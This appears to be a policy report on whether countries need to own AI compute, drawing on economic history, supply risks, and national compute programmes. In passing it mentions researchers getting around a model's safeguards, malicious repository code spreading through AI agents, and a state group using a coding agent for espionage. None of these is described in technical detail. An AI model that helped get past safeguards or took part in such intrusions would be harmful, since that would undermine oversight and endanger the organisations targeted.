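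Jeffrey Ding disputes this theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that power shifts towards the country that most widely adopts a general-purpose technology, whoever invented it. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in most industries and works well with other new technologies. Spreading it takes many ordinary engineers, so Ding gives most weight to education and training. His examples include evening lectures at the mechanics' institutes of industrial Britain and modern computer science degrees.

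*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises and criticises Ding's main cases, the three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had enough mechanics and engineers to bring machinery into one trade after another. In the second, Germany was famous for its chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts throughout its manufacturing. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American firms put computers to wider use and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Japan's case is the hardest to explain with leading-sector theory, which predicted a change of leader that did not happen.

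Drezner objects that it is hard to know in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding replies that patents offer an early clue, because the vocabulary of such a technology appears in many kinds of patents. Drezner also complains that the productivity gains take decades to arrive, too long to interest most politicians, and that Ding says little about who loses from a new technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that Ding doesn't specify beforehand what makes a training system effective. Without such a test, it is easy to credit whatever schools the winning country happened to have.

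David Kang, another of the reviewers, thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States largely because it had far fewer people, which is not a problem for China. Ding answers that Japan came closer than China has. In the early 1990s, Japan's total GDP reached 71% of America's and its GDP per person about 85%, while China's total GDP is now around 65% of America's. There have been too few changes of leadership to tell which of them is right.

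If Ding is right, a country needs compute mainly so that its firms and public services can run AI, and many of them could do that on rented machines. An early start would also matter less, because earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread, and a country would replace its first chips several times in that period. AI may spread faster, and Wei and Solingen ask whether it is a special case because it replaces workers. They also think Ding neglects dependence on foreign platforms and standards. Even a country that uses AI widely could rely on machines that someone else can switch off.

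### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

Some of the best evidence that a temporary head start can have lasting effects comes from the Napoleonic Wars. British inventors mechanised cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century, and France was slow to follow. In 1790 France had an estimated 900 spinning jennies, an early spinning machine, and Britain had 18,000. French manufacturers could obtain drawings of the machines, but few people in France had experience of using them because Britain banned the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843.

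In 1806 Napoleon closed the ports under his control to British goods. Smugglers kept the trade going through places such as Malta and Gibraltar, but these long detours raised shipping costs far more for northern France than for the south. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) treated this difference as a natural experiment. For 88 French departments (administrative districts), it compared how much longer the cheapest route from London became with the growth in mechanical spindles between 1803 and 1812.

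Across the French Empire, the number of spindles rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. Departments that lost more of their trade with Britain gained more spindles. A department at the 75th percentile of lost trade gained more spindles per person than one at the 25th, and the difference was about as large as the average department's total per person in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which faced less British competition and had no new technology, did not follow this pattern.

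The protected departments kept their lead long after the war. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. A jenny wore out in about ten years, so the original machines can't explain the lasting lead. Juhász attributes it to workers and firms learning from experience and from one another. In France as a whole, the number of spindles grew about threefold by 1840 and nearly fivefold by 1887, so the early departments roughly kept their share of a growing industry.

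The wider benefit faded sooner. Industrial output per person was higher in the protected departments in 1860, but by 1896 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Juhász (2018), the published version of *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, likewise finds no gain after the second half of the nineteenth century.

The size of these effects is uncertain because, by the usual statistical test, the blockade only weakly predicts which departments had more spindles in 1812. Tariffs also protected French spinners after the war. In an economic history blog post, *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, Pseudoerasmus (2016) suggests that protection may have kept old hand-powered machines in use. As late as the 1840s, the median French spinning firm had no steam-powered machines. But cotton goods made up 7.5% of French exports by 1828, so at least some firms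 could compete abroad.

The same history shows a latecomer catching up. The early departments stayed ahead of other parts of France, but France as a whole was behind Britain and built up its industry while war kept British goods expensive. The US ban on chip sales to China may be helping Huawei in a similar way. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász cautioned that multinational companies now move technology and people between countries much more easily. Followers may therefore need less protection today than French spinners did.

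### Dams and the Tennessee Valley

Hydroelectric dams are a closer parallel to data centres, because they are also large fixed investments that supply other businesses. *The Power of Hydroelectric Dams* (Severnini, 2014) compared American counties that got a large dam in the twentieth century with weighted mixes of counties that had suitable rivers but no dam.

Before about 1950, power lines couldn't carry electricity efficiently over long distances, so cheap power attracted factories and workers to areas near dams. Manufacturers in counties with early dams paid roughly 45% less for electricity in 1947. Population density in these counties was about 51% higher after 30 years than it would otherwise have been, and 139% higher after 60 years. By 2000 the difference in electricity prices was no longer statistically significant, but the counties had kept growing. Severnini attributes about half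 of the effect after 50 years to firms and workers benefiting from being near each other. The published version of *The Power of Hydroelectric Dams* (Severnini, 2023) also finds that early dams more than doubled local population density after 50 years.

Dams built after 1950 had no statistically significant effect in the 2014 study and only modest effects in the published one. By then, high-voltage lines could carry the power elsewhere, and coal and gas plants had become more competitive. A data centre opening today resembles these later dams because its customers can be in another country. It would be more like an early dam if governments stopped companies from selling compute across borders.

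The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a useful test of what remains after government subsidies end. Congress created this federal corporation in 1933 to build dams, roads and a canal in one of the poorest parts of the United States. At the programme's peak in the early 1950s, federal subsidies equalled about 10% of household income in the region. They fell sharply after 1959, when Congress required the TVA's power business to finance itself.

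In *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, Kline and Moretti (2013) compared the 163 counties of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) with similar counties elsewhere. One comparison group was made up of areas where Congress had considered creating similar authorities but never did. Between 1940 and 1960, farm and factory employment each grew faster in the TVA counties than in the comparison groups, by about 10 to 12 percentage points a decade. Over the next four decades, farm employment grew more slowly, by 13 to 16 points a decade, which more than reversed the earlier gain. Factory employment continued to grow faster, but only by a little over 3 points a decade.

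The gain in factory jobs may not be permanent either. In Kline and Moretti's model, it should eventually fade as the original infrastructure wears out, though this could take a very long time. They also find that the national benefit was smaller than the local one. The new infrastructure raised American manufacturing productivity by about 0.3%, and the programme's benefits of $23.8 billion exceeded its costs of $17.3 billion. But the productivity gained from factories clustering in the Tennessee Valley was offset by losses in the places where those factories and workers would otherwise have gone.

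A government that subsidises an AI cluster in one region could likewise mistake a local gain for a national one. A cluster that drew business from abroad would still benefit the host country, even if the world gained nothing overall. But workers move between American counties far more easily than between countries, so a national cluster might grow more slowly than the TVA's did.

### How latecomers catch up

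The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that starting late has advantages. A latecomer can borrow technology that others paid to develop and go straight to the newest equipment. Gerschenkron noticed that late industrialisers in nineteenth-century Europe often grew in sudden spurts and built large factories. But they needed institutions that could raise a lot of money, such as the big investment banks in Germany and the state in Russia. A late buyer of AI compute is in a similar position, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar but catching up takes many of them at once.

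New technologies also reach followers sooner than they used to. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the delay was much shorter for recent technologies. The average delay was more than a century for steam and motor ships and well under 20 years for personal computers.

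*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) examined 25 technologies and found that poor countries had narrowed the gap with rich ones in how soon a technology arrived, but that the gap in how intensively people used it had widened. In an earlier version of the paper, these two trends accounted for about 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. AI services have already reached most countries, so most of the difference between countries may come from how much they use them. A country with access to the same models as others could still fall behind if its firms lacked the skills to use them or the money to run them at scale.

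Semiconductors are the most relevant example of catching up. American companies invented the integrated circuit and led the industry for about 25 years. Japanese companies, helped by a joint government-industry research programme in the late 1970s, overtook them in memory chips and then, in the mid-1980s, in total chip sales. South Korea's Samsung entered the market for modern memory chips in 1983 with a design licensed from the American company Micron, and within about ten years it was the world's largest memory chip maker.

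Taiwan started by licensing technology from the American company RCA in 1976. Its government helped found TSMC in 1987, and the company grew by making chips that other companies had designed. TSMC now dominates advanced chipmaking, and South Korean companies make much of the memory in AI chips. Two former latecomers therefore control much of the supply that the American lead in compute depends on.

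All three latecomers could license foreign technology, buy foreign production equipment and sell to American customers. When Japan's success alarmed the US government, the two countries signed an agreement in 1986 that set minimum prices for Japanese chips and encouraged Japan to buy more foreign ones, but it did not cut off Japan's supplies. China faces much tighter limits, so its neighbours' success is weak evidence that it will catch up as quickly. Overtaking the leaders has also become harder, because a modern chip factory costs far more than one did in the 1980s and only a few companies have the experience to run one.

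### Which cases resemble AI compute?

The table compares these cases with AI compute.

| Case | How fast the asset aged | Could people use it from elsewhere? | Did know-how spread? | Were rivals denied inputs? | Did the lead last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cotton regions | About ten years | Yes, but the blockade made British yarn expensive | Slowly, through practice | Britain withheld machines and workers from all of France | Yes in spinning; the wider gain faded by 1896 |
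| Dams before 1950 | Over decades | Only nearby | Not a major obstacle | No, but good river sites were limited | Usually |
| Dams after 1950 | Over decades | Yes | Not a major obstacle | No | Little or no lead appeared |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | Over decades, with maintenance | Mostly nearby | Not a major obstacle | No | In manufacturing, not in farming |
| Memory chips, 1970s to 1990s | Within a few years | Yes | Quickly, through licences and hiring | Mostly not | No; it passed to Japan and then South Korea |
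| AI compute | Within a few years | Yes, if the supplier and its government allow it | Quickly for AI models, slowly for chipmaking | Yes for China, partly for some others | Not yet known |

In cotton spinning, the lead outlasted the machines that created it, so an early start in AI could still matter even though chips soon lose their value. But the spinning regions stayed ahead because mill owners kept buying machines and workers kept learning. A country that installed a stock of chips and then stopped would have neither advantage.

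The later dams are the best guide to what a country can expect from hosting foreign-owned data centres. Customers can use the compute from elsewhere, and a data centre employs too few people to create much of a cluster by itself, judging by Bahar and Wright's job figures. A country might gain more if AI developers and chip designers settled near the data centres, but they have little need to.

The contest between the United States and China has no exact precedent among earlier technologies. It combines short-lived equipment that can be used remotely with an effort to deny inputs to a large and technically skilled rival. The nearest equivalent is Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, which did not fully stop the technology from spreading. Juhász describes how the French government sent industrial spies, subsidised British machine builders who moved to France and paid the wages of at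 least 100 foreign workers. France had hundreds of machines in use as a result, but it was still far behind Britain when the Napoleonic blockade began.

Today's export controls may hold for longer, because chipmaking equipment is much harder to copy. A spinning jenny cost about seven times a spinner's weekly wage, and mechanics could build one from drawings and some advice. ASML's chip-printing machines depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. The finished chips are much easier to smuggle or rent than the machines, so the comparison is better evidence for a lasting lead in chipmaking than for one in using compute.

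Lists of historical cases are likely to include too many successes, because people remember the industries that survived. In 1988, Japan's memory chip industry would have seemed to prove that a government could build a lasting lead, but the country's last big memory chip maker went bankrupt in 2012. France had millions of homes online through its Minitel terminals years before the World Wide Web existed, but this did not make it a leader on the internet. According to the American Economic Association, Juhász found that policies to protect young industries coincided with rapid growth in South Korea and Taiwan but with stagnation in Latin America.

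Studies that include failures are more reliable than a list of examples. Severnini's average for early dams includes counties that fell back after 1950 as well as those that kept growing, and the TVA study uses regions where the programme never happened as a comparison. Research on wartime bombing looks at the opposite of a head start, a sudden loss that puts a city behind its rivals. Severnini notes that almost all the bombed cities in these studies returned to their prewar growth paths.

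## Must a country own compute to be secure?

A country can be secure without owning most of the compute it uses, but it probably needs to control some. A foreign government can cut off a rented AI model within a day, and drones can destroy a data centre at home. A country can protect itself against a cut-off by keeping a model stored on some domestic machines, and against drones by keeping copies somewhere else.

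### What "secure" and "sovereign" mean

Compute is secure if it keeps working when a supplier, a foreign government or an attacker tries to interrupt it. It is sovereign if a state can rely on it without permission from another state or a foreign company. A state-owned data centre within range of hostile drones may be sovereign but not secure.

Governments and institutes mean very different things by "sovereign". South Korea's lead AI strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of an AI system depends on a foreign company or government, according to Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) also counts compute from trusted partners abroad as sovereign, provided there are enforceable safeguards. Britain's AI plan includes three tiers: compute that the state owns or allocates, private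 compute on British soil, and compute abroad through partners.

### How access can fail

Export bans on chips usually work slowly, but they can also affect data centres that are already running. Those abroad that already supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a US licence, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

A supplier can withdraw a model much faster. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, the US commerce department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Customers who used the models through other companies' clouds lost access too. Owning a data centre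 wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic doesn't let customers download its models.

The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*. Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, is more doubtful, because the software stays in the United States when a foreigner sends a question to an American server. One customer sued on 23 June. On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

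Foreign legal orders can also expose data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad. According to Chatham House, the Canadian government warned in a November 2025 paper that such demands put Canada's data sovereignty at risk. Chatham House doesn't describe a case in which the US government used the act to take another government's AI data.

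Price rises can reduce a buyer's access to rented compute even when nobody orders a cutoff. H100 rental prices rose 40% in early 2026, so a ministry with a fixed budget could rent about 29% less computing than before.

Sabotage is the least documented danger. Attackers have planted malicious code in public software repositories, where AI agents can pick it up and spread it. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Neither case disabled a country's AI compute.

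### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a site in Bahrain owned by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and damaged it. In *Iran's revenge*, Chan (2026) reports that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that water from fighting the fires caused more damage.

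AWS plans for the loss of a single building. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of each other. If one data centre fails, others in its zone take over its work. This protects customers well against an ordinary fire or power cut, but a military campaign can hit several sites within 100 kilometres.

The disruption seemed limited at first. By the end of April, AWS listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and had suspended billing there, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). A second zone in Bahrain failed the same month, which took AWS's whole Bahrain region offline. In September, AWS acknowledged that it couldn't recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones, as Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS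 facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports.

Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups where they had them. A law requiring them to keep all their data at home would have made permanent losses more likely. After large cyberattacks in 2007, Estonia became concerned about its dependence on digital services. As a precaution, it signed an agreement in 2017 to keep essential government records in Luxembourg under Estonian control. The World Economic Forum calls this arrangement a digital embassy.

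A government-owned data centre in the same place could have burned just as easily, though American ownership may have made these sites more attractive targets. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, Emirati officials are now considering underground data centres. Building underground would raise the cost of building at home.

### Who runs the data centres that governments call sovereign?

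In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. They searched 193 countries and found projects in 123, collecting data until the third quarter of 2024. For each project, they tried to identify the operator, meaning the company that runs the site or provides its cloud services. They used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity. Investment across the projects, some of them only planned, totals $360 billion.

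| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues conclude that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment, but they appear to count Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Chinese companies' sites outside China account for only 1%, so the foreign share should be about 49% and the domestic share about 15%. The operator of the other 36% is unknown, so the foreign share could be anywhere from 49% to 85%.

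The researchers asked an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", and gave partnerships with large companies as one example. The sample is therefore suitable for studying what governments call sovereign, but the wording may have turned up more American cloud companies than a full census would.

An American operator gives Washington a legal claim on a site even when the building is abroad. Richardson and colleagues estimate how far such claims could extend by adding the 54% of the world's computing capacity located in the United States to the American-operated share of the rest:

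0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

Washington's claim on 76% of the world's compute capacity doesn't guarantee control, because it would still need the company to comply, and the host government might resist. But a country that uses domestic operators still depends on the United States, because every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American-designed ones.

### One data centre, layer by layer

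Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster planned for Abu Dhabi, shows that a domestic site can depend on many foreign suppliers. The UAE provides the land and power, but the chips come from Nvidia, are made in Taiwan, and run on Nvidia's software. Under the plan announced in 2025, the Emirati company G42 builds the site, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The main models would come from OpenAI, which keeps its most capable ones closed.

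Washington could therefore refuse a licence for replacement chips, order the operators to drop a customer, or restrict the models as it did with Anthropic's. If the Emirates took over the machines, they could run their own open-weight Falcon models on the installed chips, but they would need engineers who could run the system without its American operators. The Emirates also depend on OpenAI wanting the space, and by September 2026, more than a year after the announcement, OpenAI hadn't signed a lease.

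### What a smaller country can achieve

In *Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey make the most detailed case for national fallbacks. They argue that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence and that the June order proved a foreign government can withdraw them. Britain's cyber security agency found that, in 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. An attempt cost about £65. A country without comparable models might struggle to defend itself against attackers who have them.

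The danger is mostly in the future, because attackers still rely on basic weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with little money would almost certainly protect itself better today by fixing those weaknesses than by training a model.

Some of the restrictions they discuss were no longer in force when they published:

| US measure | What it restricted | Status |
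|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chip exports to most countries, and the parameters of the most advanced closed models | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreigners' use of two models | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies, and most shipments to five more countries | In force since 19 November 2026 |

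The commerce department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, but formally withdrew it only this November, according to National Law Review. Woodward and Rogoyski date the withdrawal to May 2025. The November rule doesn't ban American chips from data centres in allied countries, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, but it limits whom those data centres can serve without a licence.

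Lifting a legal restriction doesn't always restore access. In early July, Australian agencies could use Fable again but not Mythos, which Anthropic had restored only for certain American organisations. The commerce department also reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement.

Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier training is out of reach for almost every country. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. The final run may be the more affordable part. Anthropic's chief science officer says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At September's rental prices for H100s, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $230 million if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. A country would also have to pay for the experiments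 and researchers behind that run, and pay again for the next model.

Running an existing model is much cheaper. They estimate that a domestic site for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. They advise storing the model's parameters within the country, because a government could also restrict the websites that distribute them. The machines must also be large enough to run the model. The developer of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, recommends at least 64 linked chips.

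This fallback would be useful but weaker than the best closed models. British and American government testers tested models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference.

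One objection is that export controls on software fail. The United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s, but the knowledge spread anyway, and the government had largely given up by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that a country could suffer harm in the months or years before such controls collapse. Another objection is that June was an aberration. They answer that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works.

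Satellite navigation is the best precedent for those who argue that a country must own its compute. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with the United States. Russia revived its system and China built one, and together the three cost tens of billions of dollars. But a navigation satellite works for many years, while a frontier model falls behind within months, so an independent AI programme would be harder to sustain.

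### Five ways to secure access

| Strategy | Failures it covers | Cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning compute | Orders to foreign cloud companies; price rises; model withdrawal, if open-weight models are stored on site | Tens of millions of dollars for a small site, billions for a large cluster | Replacement chips; attacks at home |
| Hosting foreign firms | Loss of connections abroad; some legal disputes, because local law applies to the site | Land, power and often tax breaks | Orders from the operator's government; model withdrawal; attacks at home |
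| Renting from several suppliers | Failure, price rises or damage at one supplier | Rent, plus the work of keeping a second system ready | Orders that cover every supplier from one country; a general shortage |
| Pooling with allies | Attacks on one member; costs too high for one country | A share of the bill and less say over use | Chip bans; disputes over who comes first in a crisis |
| Holding part of the supply chain | Deliberate cut-offs, by making them costly | Usually decades of industrial investment | Attacks; accidents; cut-offs that go ahead anyway |

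Only the United States and China come close to owning everything they need, according to the World Economic Forum, and both still rely on foreign suppliers for some of it. A country that relies on partners needs good networks at home but not large data centres, so it can start sooner and with less money. Most countries mix strategies. Singapore runs more than 70% of its eligible government systems on commercial clouds, but in 2024 it committed S$270 million to a new national supercomputer.

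Renting from several suppliers protects a country against a government order only if the suppliers answer to different governments. Washington could give three American cloud providers the same order. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different AI-producing countries, plus an open-weight fallback. In practice, the second country would usually be China, which has its own laws on state access to data.

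Pooling already works for scientific computing in Europe, where countries share supercomputers through the EuroHPC programme. In *Who controls data controls the future* (The Korea Times, 2026), the technology executive Bijan Burnard argues that smaller countries would get better results from jointly governed regional compute than from acting alone. Members would need to agree in advance who gets the machines in an emergency, when they might all want more compute at once.

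Holding part of the supply chain gives a country something to bargain with, but no backup supply. The Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC, yet Dutch and Taiwanese users lost access to Fable in June along with everyone else. A government may also lack the power to direct its own companies, and some governments may not know what they could bargain with. Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity, and compare them with 117 policy documents. A third of the elements don't appear in any document, while four, including public subsidies and national datasets, account for about a third of all references.

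### Is dependence cheaper?

Renting is cheaper for a country that needs compute only some of the time. Suppose an H100 costs $25,000, the building and equipment around it cost another $25,000, and everything lasts five years. The owner pays $1.14 an hour whether or not the chip is in use, plus about 14 cents of electricity for each hour of use. At September's rent of $3.28 an hour, owning is cheaper only if the chip is in use more than about 36% of the time. At the June 2025 rent of $2.36, it would have to be in use more than half the time. Staff and interest would raise both thresholds.

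A country that rents compute also avoids being stuck with the wrong machines. If demand is lower than expected or better chips arrive, it can stop renting, whereas an owner has already paid. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks in 12% of the projects they studied, including delays, cancellations and trouble finding customers. Owning compute as an emergency backup looks especially wasteful. If it were busy 10% of the time, each hour of use would cost about $11.50, more than three times the rental price.

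But access may fail when it matters most. A war or diplomatic crisis makes a cut-off both more likely and more harmful. Suppose one year in 20 brings a crisis, with a 50% chance of a cut-off that costs the country $2 billion. In other years the chance is 1% and the cost is $100 million. The expected loss is about $51 million a year, nearly all of it from crisis years. Multiplying the average chance of a cut-off by its average cost would give less than $7 million, which is too low because the chance and the cost rise together.

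With these assumed odds, a $100 million domestic site that lasted five years would cost $20 million a year and would be worth building even if it prevented only half of the loss. A $4 billion cluster would cost $800 million a year over the same five years, which would be too much to justify building it.

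## What have national compute plans delivered?

National compute plans have delivered most where people were already waiting to use the machines. Britain's two AI supercomputers became fully operational in 2025 and are now running short of capacity. The European Union announced its "AI gigafactories" in February 2025 but has not yet chosen who will build them. Many of the data centres that China's local governments encouraged stood largely idle. The biggest additions to computing capacity came from American companies building for their own customers.

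### Capacity, effectiveness and resilience

The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) was the first general guide to planning national compute. The OECD found that no country then had a specific plan for its AI compute. The blueprint advises governments to ask how much compute their country has, how much it needs and how it compares with other countries. It divides a plan into three parts.

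- **Capacity** is the supply of compute and the demand for it, now and in future. The OECD separates compute that exists from compute that people can get access to.
- **Effectiveness** is whether people can put the machines to use, which depends on skills, laws, research, prices and access rights.
- **Resilience** covers security, ownership, supply chains and the energy and water that data centres consume.

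National compute plans can easily neglect whether people can use the compute effectively. In preliminary results from an OECD survey of compute users, 44% named cost as their main obstacle, 20% expertise and 13% availability. This suggests that a new data centre alone would not have helped many of the respondents.

The OECD also distinguishes "scaling up" from "scaling out". A government scales up by paying for a few large systems that can train complex models, and scales out by paying for many small ones that students and ordinary researchers can use. Thailand and Indonesia have scaled out by helping universities install small clusters. The OECD adds that a good workstation is enough for some purposes.

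The blueprint is mostly a list of questions, with little guidance on how to answer them. Two of the three co-chairs of its expert group worked for Nvidia and Anthropic, which both gain when governments make compute a priority, though the blueprint does include renting from foreign cloud companies as an option for governments to consider. The comparison with other countries is the least useful of its three opening questions, because a country can have far less compute than its neighbour and still have enough for its own purposes.

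### What a needs estimate should contain

Before a government buys chips, it should know who will use them, for what, at what times of day, and who will pay. It should also know what renting the same compute would cost. The amount of work then gives the number of chips:

chips needed = chip-hours of work per year ÷ (8,760 × share of the time the chips are busy)

Suppose a country has 200 research projects that each need 50,000 H100-hours a year, or 10 million hours in total. If the chips are busy 70% of the time, it needs about 1,630 of them. Suppose it also has 500,000 civil servants who each use 50,000 tokens on each of 220 working days. If each chip processes 400 tokens a second, that adds only 3.8 million chip-hours a year. But if the civil servants' demand all falls within an eight-hour working day, serving it takes about 2,170 chips, which sit idle at night.

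Two separate clusters would need about 3,800 chips between them. A shared cluster of about 2,250 could do both jobs if most of the research ran at night and at weekends. Planners who started from a target number of chips would miss this saving.

Estimates of a country's compute demand need to be checked against world supply. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports an estimate that the consultancy Technopolis made for the British government, which puts the country's demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Meeting today's demand would take roughly 4 million H100s running all year, about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Meeting the 2031 demand would take 126 million, about six times that world total.

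Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15% of current demand, or at least 5 billion hours. Britain's two AI supercomputers have about 6,500 chips, which could supply fewer than 60 million hours a year. Either the estimate includes a lot of computing that doesn't run on AI chips, or its units are wrong. The survey behind it also over-represents people who already use national facilities. Both problems make the estimate a poor basis for deciding how many chips to buy.

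### Announced and running

The table separates what governments and companies have promised from what is in service. The amounts of money aren't directly comparable, because some are public budgets and others include private plans.

| Programme | Promise | Money | Running | Main users | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Faster private building | Over $400 billion of company spending in 2025 | About 4.1 million H100-equivalents at tracked frontier sites | AI developers and cloud customers | American companies, under American law |
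| China | A national network for sharing compute | State and company money | Many sites, with low use reported in 2025 | Companies and public bodies | Chinese operators, partly with foreign chips |
| EU gigafactories | Up to seven sites | Up to €10 billion public, €20 billion private | None | None yet | European consortia with mostly American chips |
| UK AI Research Resource | 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030 | Over £1 billion for expansion | About 22 AI exaFLOPS | Universities and start-ups | Publicly funded, with American chips |
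| India | Subsidised chips for local developers | About $1.2 billion for the whole AI mission | About 38,000 chips on offer at the end of 2025 | Start-ups and researchers | Private providers, with foreign chips |
| United Arab Emirates | A five-gigawatt campus | About $148 billion of AI investment at home and abroad | First cluster still without a lease from OpenAI in September 2026 | Mainly OpenAI, as planned | US export conditions |

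The United States has no central plan for how much compute to build. Companies decide, and the federal government mostly tries to remove obstacles. In July 2025 President Trump ordered faster permits for large data centres, and the energy department offered developers land at four of its sites. Some of the private spending figures are only plans. Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* lists OpenAI's $500 billion programme and Anthropic's $50 billion one next to the roughly $180 billion that each of the largest cloud companies had set aside for 2026, but only the cloud companies' figure is a budget for a single year.

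China has planned more centrally. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, launched in 2022, directs data centres to inland provinces with cheap land and power. Local governments then competed to attract the centres. In July 2025 Reuters reported that many of the new centres were using 20% to 30% of their capacity, and that Beijing was planning a national network to sell the surplus. MIT Technology Review had earlier cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused.

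Many AI chips sat idle despite the country's shortage, partly because they were spread across small, remote clusters. A few hundred chips in a remote province can't train a frontier model, and their distance from the coastal cities makes them less suitable for services that need quick responses. Many sites also had weak or mismatched chips. A network that moves work to idle machines still can't turn scattered clusters into one large one. The reports of idle chips are more than a year old, and the shortage of 2026 may have brought some of these machines into use.

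An H100 that is often idle can cost more to own than to rent. Under the earlier ownership cost assumptions, each hour of useful work costs $3.94 if the chip is busy 30% of the time and $5.84 if it is busy 20% of the time. Renting one cost $2.36 an hour in June 2025.

India's government subsidises start-ups' and researchers' access to chips supplied by private companies, instead of building a large national data centre. One beneficiary is Sarvam, whose models are trained on Indian languages and serve users in health and education. Woodward and Rogoyski describe India's approach as deployment-led because it aims to provide useful local services rather than match the best American models. The scheme offers 38,000 chips, but that figure doesn't measure how much they have been used.

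The Gulf states have the largest plans relative to their size. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN wants 2,200 megawatts of data centres and plans to invest more than $100 billion. To get American chips, the Emirates accepted export conditions and limits on their cooperation with China. Dependence on foreign partners is common. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security in which about 70% of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

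### Europe's gigafactories

The EU originally described a gigafactory as a site with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, large enough to train frontier models. In February 2025 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced €20 billion to help create four of them. By June the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to RCR Wireless' *Europe sees huge interests in AI gigafactories* (2025). Together the respondents planned to buy at least three million chips.

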